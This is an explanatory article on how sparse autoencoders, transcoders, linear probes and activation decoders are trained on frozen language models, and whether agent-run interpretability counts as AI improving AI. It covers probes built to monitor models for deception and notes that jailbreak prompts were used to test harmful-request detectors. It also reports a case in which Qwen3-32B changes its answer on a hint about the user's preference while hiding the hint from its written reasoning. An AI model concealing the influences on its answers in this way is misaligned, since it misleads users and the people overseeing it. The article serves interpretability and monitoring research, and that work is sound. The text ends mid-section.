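# Training sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes on frozen models: tool-building or AI improving AI?

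## What is trained and what stays fixed

A large language model is a computer program that turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through many stages of arithmetic, and produces text again. An automatic training process, rather than a developer, sets the billions of adjustable numbers that determine this arithmetic, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the model gets from input to output. Much of this research involves training a second, usually much smaller model on the numbers the first one computes internally as it runs. The first model does not change. AI systems now do some of this work, which raises the question of whether it counts as building scientific instruments or as AI improving AI.

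### One job and three parties

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent (a language model that can run code and act on the results over many steps) to find out how another language model represents deception. This example combines tasks that each have precedents in published work.

The agent first needs examples of lies and of comparable honest statements. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether it contains a falsehood that the model has reason to recognise as one. They built many of these by taking a conversation whose answer was already labelled truthful or deceptive, then adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The reply is a lie if it is "No" after a truthful answer or "Yes" after a deceptive one.

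Next the agent runs the model on the texts and saves the numbers it computes internally. Hollinsworth and colleagues recorded these at six points spaced evenly between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The agent uses such recordings to train a sparse autoencoder and a linear probe. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each recorded list of numbers from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Researchers call each entry a feature and hope that it matches one recognisable concept. The recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is to collect recordings from a single layer over a large body of text, train the autoencoder on them, and then check each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The linear probe is a weighted sum of the recorded numbers that predicts one property, in this case whether the statement is a lie.

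Then the agent looks for features that are active on lies and inactive elsewhere, compares them with the probe, and writes its report. If it is careful, it will describe the probe's direction as one way of reading deception from the model, since there may be dozens. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and fitted a new probe. They counted about 20 directions that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

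The job has three parties, and the rest of the discussion depends on keeping them apart.

| Party | What it does in the job | Its weights during the job |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Processes the texts while the agent records its internal numbers | Fixed |
| Assistant model | Plans the work, writes and runs the code, reports | Fixed |
| Auxiliary module (the sparse autoencoder; separately, the probe) | Learns from the recordings | Change at every training step |

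One language model can fill the first two roles at once, for example when a developer has a model study a copy of itself, but the right-hand column stays the same.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* is also a precedent for the agent's side of the job. It describes a loop in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, trained sparse autoencoders and tried changes to their design, largely without supervision. The loop used synthetic data, though, and the author had not been able to confirm the gains on language models.

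### Weights, activations and one step of training

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text, so they differ from text to text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces activations in roughly this way, as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out.

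The computation runs through a stack of layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, or vector. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them, and adds the result back in:

h_next = h + f(h; W)

Here h is a token's vector as it enters the layer, W is the layer's weights, and f is the layer's computation, which may also use the vectors of earlier tokens. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so a running total passes through the whole model. Researchers call this total the residual stream and usually record activations from it. Recording an activation means copying h for one token at one layer.

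A small example worked by hand shows what training does to a probe. Suppose an activation has only two entries, h = (2, −1), and comes from a lie, so the right answer is 1. The probe starts with weights w = (0.5, 0.5). Its weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), converts this to a 0.62 probability that the statement is a lie. A loss function gives a single number for how wrong the output is. For a probe of this kind, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Here it is 0.47, and it would be zero if the probe were certain and correct.

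The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. For this loss, the gradient is the probability minus the right answer, multiplied by the activation, which gives (0.62 − 1) × (2, −1), or about (−0.76, 0.38). Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become about (0.576, 0.462), the probability for the same activation rises to 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41. A real run repeats this step many times, normally averaging the gradient across a batch of examples before each move.

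Sparse autoencoders and the target model learn by the same procedure, but with different losses. The target model's developer first trained it with a loss that measures how badly it predicts the next token. The arithmetic of a single training step doesn't show whether the step is building a tool or a model. The two kinds of training differ in which weights change, how many there are, and what the loss measures.

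The auxiliary module can have a few thousand weights or nearly a billion. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with about 9 billion weights. An activation in that model has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe on one layer needs 3,584 weights and a constant. The sparse autoencoder stores two lists of 3,584 weights for each feature, one to detect the feature and one to rebuild the activation from it. Multiplying these numbers gives about 940 million weights, roughly a tenth as many as the target model has.

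This kind of research usually involves both an AI worker and a training run, but some versions of the job need no training run. The agents that Tan and colleagues tested searched a dictionary that other researchers had already trained and published. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) replaced the dictionary with a database of about 26 million recorded activations, each with its surrounding text. An agent built probes from this database by averaging one group of activations and subtracting the average of another, which requires no loss function or repeated updates. In tests mainly on Gemma-2-9B, the method outperformed both a public sparse autoencoder and an activation decoder (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

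### What "frozen" means

A model is frozen during a job if none of its weights receives an update. Write θ for the target model's weights, φ for the auxiliary module's, L for the loss and η for the step size. One training step is then

φ ← φ − η · ∂L/∂φ  while  θ ← θ.

The researcher's code gives the optimizer a list of weights to update, and the target model's weights are not on the list. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes this way. The target's weight file would be identical before and after training.

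The opening example is the simplest case. The agent runs the target model, stores the activations, and trains the sparse autoencoder only on those. It could delete the target model before training and still get the same sparse autoencoder.

Gradients can pass through a frozen model without changing its weights. This happens when a researcher trains an autoencoder mainly to keep the target model working when the rebuilt activation replaces the original, rather than to rebuild the activation as closely as possible. The code inserts the rebuilt activation at, say, layer 20, runs the remaining layers, and measures the loss at the target model's output. To find out how each of the autoencoder's weights affected that loss, the computer traces the effect backwards through all the layers above layer 20. Those layers add to the computation, but their own weights stay fixed, so someone who measured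 only the processor's workload couldn't tell that the target model was frozen.

Nor does a frozen model always behave the same. Tan and colleagues test whether a feature matters by steering, which means adding the feature's direction d to the activation while the model runs:

h ← h + α · d

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added. With a suitable feature and a large enough α, the model starts to write about the feature's concept, or in Portuguese, even when the prompt did not ask for it. When the researcher stops adding the direction, the old behaviour returns because the weights have not changed. "Frozen" means that the weights are fixed, so a tool attached to a frozen model can still change its output.

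The assistant model's weights also stay fixed. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a loop in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a report after each round of experiments and could see its earlier rounds when it planned the next. It also reports that this history led the model to favour variations on whatever had worked first. The model's behaviour shifted during the project because the text in its context had changed.

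Activation decoders are harder to classify because the auxiliary module is itself a language model, and often starts as a copy of the target. For comparison, Balasubramanian and Feizi used a decoder built from Gemma-2-9B-IT by training a small set of weights added to the original ones. The target model stays frozen, since only the weights added to the copy are updated. But the result is a modified language model that can answer questions in words, and it is harder to justify calling that a measuring instrument than calling a weighted sum one.

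"Frozen" means only that the model's weights stay fixed while an agent studies it. The model may go back into training the following week, perhaps with changes that the agent suggested in its report.

### Why the classification matters now

Until recently, what people called this work made little practical difference. In 2025 and 2026, however, politicians, researchers and one leading AI company proposed limits on using AI to improve AI, or on advanced AI development in general. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on September 3, 2026 that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Later that month, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act, which *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes as a ban on self-improving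 AI until federal safeguards exist. Other proposals would cap the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, in a training run. On November 30, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Few of the proposals specify how they would apply to interpretability tools. The job with the deception probe involves both an AI system doing AI research and a training run, so a broadly worded rule on either could cover it, while a narrowly worded one could miss it altogether.

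There are three main views on how to classify the job. On the first, it is ordinary tool-building, because the thing trained is an instrument for examining a model and the model itself doesn't change. On the second, it is AI training, whatever its purpose, and falls under any limit that applies to training. On the third, it counts as AI improving AI only if its results feed back into a general-purpose model, even if an AI does the work and the work involves a training run.

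## How sparse autoencoders and transcoders are trained

Individual entries of an activation rarely mean anything on their own. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a language model represents far more concepts than its activations have entries. Each concept has its own direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of the few directions that matter for the current token. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to try to recover those directions without knowing in advance what they are.

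In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Huben and colleagues with showing that sparse autoencoders could work on small models, where they found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues did the same for OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) document a more recent version of the procedure, which they used to train sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. Those models have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the finished suite in December 2025.

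### Recording the activations

The researcher first decides where in the target model to record. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token's vector separately. In every layer, McDougall and colleagues record the output of attention, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP has added its result. They train separate autoencoders for each of these places, in at least two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, which adds up to hundreds of autoencoders for a single target model. Smaller projects usually pick one layer near the middle. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, worked mainly on layer 12 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B.

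The training text should resemble what the target model normally processes. For base models, McDougall and colleagues use text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's original training data. For chat models, they take user prompts from public datasets, have the matching Gemma model write replies, and continue training the base model's autoencoders on activations from those conversations.

Running the text through the target produces a very large number of activations. A researcher can save them to disk before training or stream them, generating them while the module trains. Streaming saves storage, but the target has to keep running until training ends. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stream activations from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about 8 billion weights. They sample up to 512 tokens from each passage and add the activations to a buffer that holds 163,840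 tokens. They draw each training batch of 8,192 tokens at random from the buffer, so that every batch mixes tokens from many passages, and refill the buffer before the next draw.

Activations also vary widely in size from layer to layer. McDougall and colleagues divide them by a constant so that the same training settings work everywhere. Zhuo and colleagues do something similar and also discard any token whose activation is more than 20 times the average size. Almost all of the discarded tokens are the first in a passage.

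### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder has two halves:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

As before, h is the activation. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per dictionary entry, and multiplying a row by h gives a score for how strongly that entry is present. The function σ sets most scores to zero, which leaves z, the list of feature strengths. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one entry's direction. Multiplying each column by its entry's strength and adding the results gives ĥ, the rebuilt activation. The terms b_enc and b_dec are adjustable constants.

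In the recipe of 2023, σ is the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Without a penalty, the module could reconstruct activations accurately by using thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

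McDougall and colleagues start each decoder column as a random vector of length one, copy it into the matching encoder row, and set the constants to zero. The encoder and decoder weights can then diverge during training. After every update, the researchers rescale the decoder columns to length one. Otherwise, the module could lower an L1 penalty by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller, without using fewer features.

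### One training step by hand

Suppose the target produces the activation h = (2, 1), and the dictionary has three entries with directions (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows start as copies of these directions. This example omits the constants and the rescaling to keep the sums short, and sets λ to 0.1.

The three scores are 2, −1 and −0.4, and ReLU turns them into z = (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which leaves out the second number. The squared error is 1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 1.2.

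For the first decoder column, the gradient is twice the reconstruction's error multiplied by the feature's strength: 2 × (0, −1) × 2 = (0, −4). The first encoder row affects the loss only through that strength. Raising the strength slightly would not change the squared error, since the reconstruction's first number is already right, but it would increase the penalty at a rate of 0.1. Multiplying this rate by the activation gives a gradient of (0.2, 0.1). The other two entries were inactive, so their gradients are zero. A step size of 0.05 gives the following update.

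| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder column of entry 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) |
| Encoder row of entry 1 | (1, 0) | (0.99, −0.005) |
| Rows and columns of entries 2 and 3 | (0, −1) and (−0.6, 0.8) | Same |
| Recorded activation | (2, 1) | Same |
| Target model's weights | Not part of the calculation | Same |
| Loss on this activation | 1.2 | 0.56 |

The first direction has turned towards the activation, and the reconstruction has moved from (2, 0) to about (1.98, 0.40). Three of the module's twelve weights changed. The target supplied only the pair (2, 1), and the step would have been the same if somebody had typed those numbers in by hand.

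### What the L1, TopK and JumpReLU variants change

The example also shows two weaknesses of the original recipe. The strength of the first feature fell from 2 to 1.975, although 2 was the right value for rebuilding the first number. An L1 penalty always pushes strengths down, so it makes features look weaker than they are. Entries 2 and 3 learned nothing. If no activation ever gives them a positive score, they never will, and researchers call such entries dead.

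Later variants choose the active features differently. In TopK, which Gao and colleagues introduced to sparse autoencoders in 2024, σ keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. With K = 1, the step above would have changed only the decoder column, not the encoder, and the loss on this activation would have fallen from 1 to 0.36. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU, also from 2024, gives each entry its own threshold, setting scores below it to zero and leaving scores above it unchanged.

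| Variant | Scores that survive | What the loss adds for sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All positive scores | λ × the sum of the strengths |
| TopK | The K largest | Nothing |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | λ × the number of active features |

JumpReLU's penalty counts active features, so it is the same whether a feature has a strength of 2 or 20 and doesn't favour weaker features. But a count changes in jumps, so its gradient with respect to the thresholds is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to train them. Researchers replace this gradient with a smoothed estimate. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU for most of their suite, with a penalty that grows as the square of the difference between the number of active features and a chosen target. They also penalise features that are active too often, and an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every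 feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

Whether JumpReLU or TopK performs better depends partly on who tunes it. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features per token with JumpReLU but got 452, and 41.2% of the dictionary was dead. With their own version of TopK, they got exactly 360, and 3.2% was dead. They were proposing the TopK version, and they note that JumpReLU is sensitive to how quickly the penalty rises. Their TopK runs also used an extra loss term that trains dead entries to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, so that the dead entries receive a gradient again. JumpReLU had a different extra term for the same purpose.

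### Transcoders predict what a layer will do

An autoencoder describes what the target has represented at one point in its computation. It doesn't describe how the target got there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with a module that imitates an MLP. Write m for the vector that enters the MLP and y for the vector that comes out. The equations are almost the same:

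z = σ(W_enc m + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + the sparsity term, if the variant has one

If the MLP turns (2, 1) into (0, 3), an autoencoder placed at its input is trained to reconstruct (2, 1), while a transcoder is trained to predict (0, 3) from the same input. The researcher records both vectors from the frozen target model.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, an accurate transcoder can replace the MLP, with the advantage that its intermediate steps are a short list of features. Its training resembles distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's outputs, although a transcoder imitates only one part of one layer.

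McDougall and colleagues also train skip transcoders, which add a term W_skip m to the output. This term handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, leaving the dictionary to represent the rest. In their tests, adding it improved accuracy at a given level of sparsity.

The evidence on whether transcoders are better than autoencoders is mixed. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found that transcoders' features were more interpretable. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) found that replacing an MLP with a transcoder damaged the target model's predictions more than passing the MLP's output through an autoencoder. These findings can both be true, since a transcoder has the harder task of predicting the MLP's output from its input, while an autoencoder only reconstructs an output it is given.

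### Cross-layer transcoders and circuit tracing

A target model may build up one concept over several layers. Separate transcoders would then show it as several features, one per layer, with no sign that they belong together. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature still reads from a single layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Zhuo and colleagues write the prediction for layer l as

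ŷ_l = Σ W_dec(l′→l) z_l′, summed over all layers l′ up to and including l,

and the loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers.

The main use is circuit tracing, in which researchers try to follow how a model arrived at a particular word. They run a prompt, replace all the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder, and hold the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, so a single number describes it. This gives a graph from the words of the prompt through the active features to the predicted word. Because the transcoder is never exact, the researchers add an error node for every layer and token to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so the share of influence that passes through them measures how much the graph leaves unexplained.

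That share is still large. Zhuo and colleagues traced 100 prompts, choosing next words that were not trivial to predict. With their best transcoder, about 62% of the influence on the predicted word ran from the prompt through features alone, compared with 59% with JumpReLU. Their improvement came from letting all layers draw on one budget of 360 active features instead of giving each layer 10. The middle layers are much harder to imitate, and with 10 features per layer the transcoder left more than 40% of the variation in layers 15 to 19 unexplained. With the shared budget, the hardest layers got up to 14 features each and the last layer got fewer than one on average.

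Cross-layer transcoders are also the clearest exception to the rule that auxiliary modules are small. The one for Qwen3-8B-Base has an encoder for each of the target's 36 layers and a decoder for every permitted pair of layers, for a total of 702 matrices. With 32,768 features per layer and activations of 4,096 entries, these matrices contain about 94 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the target. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest targets, and to save time they started from the features of single-layer modules they had already trained.

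A graph can also predict the right word through steps the model doesn't use. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues built a toy model of logical operations whose workings they knew. Where the toy model worked in several stages, the transcoder could replace them with features that contributed directly to the output. This takes fewer active features, so the sparsity penalty favours it, but it hides the intermediate steps that circuit tracing is meant to reveal. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, constructed a simpler example of the same problem for ordinary transcoders, using a target that only computes the absolute value of a number. A low loss therefore shows that the module's outputs are similar to the target's, but not that it computes them in the same way.

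### Taking the loss at the target's output

Ordinary training treats every error in the reconstruction alike, although some errors matter far more than others to what the target does next. Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024 to take the loss at the target's output instead, which is the case mentioned earlier in which gradients pass through a frozen model. McDougall and colleagues apply a later version of the idea as a short extra phase, after ordinary training, to a few of their modules. The loss for this phase is

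L = (E + α β D) / (1 + β)

where E is the ordinary reconstruction error and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the target's next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction inserted. The number β sets how much the output counts, and α rescales D to the size of E so that β has the same meaning for every module.

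D is zero when inserting the module doesn't change the target's predictions. So even the variant of training that most closely involves the target rewards the module for preserving the target's performance, not improving it. The effects of splicing a finished module into a model to change its behaviour are a separate matter.

### Whether a low loss means a good module

The standard checks after training are the number of active features, the reconstruction error, and how much worse the target model predicts the next token when the reconstruction is spliced in place of the original activations. Researchers usually report the reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Zhuo and colleagues' best cross-layer transcoder left 27% unexplained, and the JumpReLU version left 32%.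 McDougall and colleagues found that splicing consistently harmed prediction more for autoencoders on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was roughly similar. They also caution that the field has no agreed measure of a good autoencoder.

None of these figures measures whether the features mean anything. Researchers mostly use other language models to test that. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which a feature was most active and had it write a short description. A second copy read the description and 100 new passages and guessed which ones activated the feature, and the score is the proportion it got right. An average over all features can mislead, since a dictionary may contain many easily described features that are almost never active and a few unreadable ones that account for most of the dictionary's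 output. The descriptions are also often rough. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent revise such descriptions after testing them on new prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the revised description beat the first attempt for 79% of 300 features. One feature that the first attempt had linked to troubleshooting technology turned out to respond to informal French.

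Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores mean that an autoencoder has found the right features. They made artificial activations by adding together a few directions from a list of 3,200, so they knew which directions an autoencoder should find. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs they tested explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common. This matters for safety research, where the concept of interest may well be rare.

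They then used real activations to compare normally trained autoencoders with versions whose learning they had restricted. Some restricted versions kept one half of the autoencoder at its random starting values, and others kept each decoder direction close to its random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal training. On a test of editing one fact in the target model without disturbing others, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normally trained ones 0.72.

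The main comparisons somewhat favor the random versions, because a direction that stayed "close" could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. When the decoder could not move at all, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to around 0.6. However, even a completely random decoder did as well as normal training on one common test, which uses a single feature to classify text, for example by topic or sentiment. Both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder is good, although failing them can show that it is bad.

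### The negative results of 2025 and the replies

A more practical test of an autoencoder is whether it helps with a useful task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals), and tested them on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected the autoencoder to do well on these prompts because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

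An ordinary linear probe recognised harmful prompts of unfamiliar kinds better than detectors built on sparse autoencoder features. The probe, which used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.999 on these prompts, where the score is the probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Detectors with a single feature could not fit even the training data. Detectors with around 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. Part of the gap arose because the autoencoder had lost relevant information, since a linear probe scored up to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

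Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, and their team made fundamental research on them a lower priority. They were also pessimistic about transcoders, which they had not tested on the task. Their decision did not rest only on their own test, which covered just one task on one family of models. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had run similar comparisons on a wide range of datasets, including difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two are not fully independent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels suggest that reconstruction loss, which training minimises, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

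The main reply is that these tests use the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between acting on a known concept and discovering one that nobody has thought of. They found that the published negative results come from the first kind of task and the positive ones from the second. Harmful intent is a known concept with labelled examples, which are what a linear probe needs. An autoencoder is trained without labels and can find concepts that nobody expected.

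An autoencoder helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and when they checked, only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of the final detectors, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success. But it is also disputed whether autoencoders are better at finding such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar ones with simpler methods, and Smith and colleagues think they would plausibly have found theirs without an autoencoder, given more time.

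Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 despite the change in priorities, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the tension. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new autoencoder designs than about using existing autoencoders to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour. The results of 2025 favour a linear probe when an agent has labelled lies and honest statements and its task is to tell them apart. An autoencoder is worth training if the task also includes finding what else in the model differs between the two.

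## How probes and activation decoders are trained

Linear probes, which did better than autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, are also the simplest modules to train. Fitting one is logistic regression, a statistical method much older than language models. The researcher labels a set of prompts, say 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest statement, and records one activation h per prompt from the frozen target, often at the last token. The probe consists of a list of weights w and a constant b. Training repeats the step worked by hand earlier until the score w · h + b, converted to a probability, is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest statements. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the logarithmic loss from that example averaged over all the prompts.

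### Fitting and testing a probe

A small example uses four prompts and a target model whose activations have only two entries. The two lies give (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the two honest statements give (0, −1) and (−1, 0). With w and b at zero, the probe assigns each statement a probability of 0.5 of being a lie, and the loss is 0.69. With w = (1, 1) and b = −1, it assigns 0.88 to each lie and 0.12 to each honest statement, and the loss falls to 0.13. Scaling w and b up together would keep lowering the loss toward zero, because a straight line separates the two groups. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights or stop the fitting early.

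This probe consists of three numbers, and one for Qwen3-8B consists of 4,097. With that many weights and only a few dozen examples, a probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so a good score on the training examples means little. The researcher has to test the probe on statements that weren't used to fit it.

| New statement | Activation | w · h + b | Probability of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
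| Lie | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Lie | (0.5, 0.3) | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Honest | (0.5, −0.5) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Honest | (−1, −0.5) | −2.5 | 0.08 |

If the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as a lie, the probe gets three of the four statements right, or 75%. But it scores both lies higher than both honest statements, so its AUC (area under the curve), the usual measure of ranking, is 1. Random guessing would give 0.5. Smith and colleagues also used AUC. A high AUC with low accuracy means that the information is present but the cut-off is in the wrong place.

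The averaging method that Balasubramanian and Feizi used gives the same direction without fitting. The lies in the training set average (1.5, 1.5) and the honest statements average (−0.5, −0.5). The difference is (2, 2), which points the same way as (1, 1). The two methods agree exactly only because the example is symmetrical.

### Why a successful probe may read something the model doesn't use

A probe shows that a property can be read from an activation, but not that the target model uses it. For example, the later layers of the two-entry model might respond only to the difference between the entries, h₁ − h₂, while the probe above responds to their sum. Adding (1, 1) to an activation would then raise the probe's score by 2 but leave the difference, and therefore the target's output, unchanged. The probe could still be accurate on every test, perhaps because lies tend to contain certain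 words and the sum happens to track those words.

To find out whether the target uses the direction, a researcher has to add it to the activation or remove it, and see whether the target behaves differently. A probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the label, like the question marks in Smith and colleagues' harmless prompts. A probe's failure is hard to interpret too, because the target may store the property in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

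### Probes as monitors

Alain and Bengio described probing in 2016 as a diagnostic for finding which information is linearly readable at each layer of a frozen model. Researchers have since adapted probes to monitor models for signs of danger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high-stakes interactions, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used them to detect deceptive intent. Such probes often work earlier and with less compute than text classifiers.

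Probes add little computation because the target model has to compute the activations anyway. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B adds about 4,000 multiplications per token, while checking the text with a second model of the same size would take roughly 8 billion. A monitor must also combine its per-token scores into one decision about a conversation, and newer designs do this with a running average or a small attention mechanism.

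Smith and colleagues' near-perfect probe had thousands of labelled examples and a fairly visible property to detect. Concealed sycophancy is harder to detect. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) collected prompts on which Qwen3-32B switches its answer when a hint reveals what the user prefers, but never mentions the hint in its written reasoning. They fitted a probe to activations from ten prompts with the hint and ten without, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.77. They warn that this is likely an overestimate, because they scored the probe on the same data they had fitted it to.

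### From inserted activations to LatentQA

A researcher must choose the one question a probe will answer before fitting it. With an activation decoder, the researcher can write the question as text. This works because all vectors in a model's residual stream have the same number of dimensions, so the researcher can copy an activation from one run, insert it into another where a word's vector would normally go, and ask the model what the "word" means.

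Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, did this with models that had no special training for it. This is difficult because activations from a model's middle layers never appear in that position during its original training. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tested this approach on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the researchers inserted the average activation of a scientific document and asked for its topic, the model answered that the document was empty. A prompt written as the opening of an abstract worked somewhat better, but 100 of 500 outputs degenerated into repetition.

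Pan, Chen and Steinhardt responded to this problem in 2024 with LatentQA, which fine-tunes the model for the task, meaning that it continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. A proprietary language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to adopt a certain personality, along with a question and answer about its effect. The researchers run the target model on the control prompt and record its activations. They insert these into a separate decoder, ask the question (for example, "What is the assistant's tone?"), and train the decoder to produce the answer. The decoder isn't given the control prompt, so it has to get the answer from the activations or guess.

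*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and weights. The paper leaves LatentQA out of its comparison because a broken baseline would have made the paper's own method look good. Most later decoders still used LatentQA's training data.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a much wider mixture of tasks, in the hope that they would learn to answer questions of kinds they had never seen. They built them for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5. The training set for the three open models has about a million examples, or 65 million tokens:

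| Task | Examples | What the decoder must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or after the recorded activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example to "Is this statement true?" |
| LatentQA data | 64,000 | An answer about the assistant's instructions |

Context prediction needs no labels, since any text supplies its own answers, so researchers can produce as much of this data as they like.

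The prompt to the decoder names the layer that the activations came from, contains one placeholder token per activation, and ends with the question. After the decoder's second layer, the code adds each recorded activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

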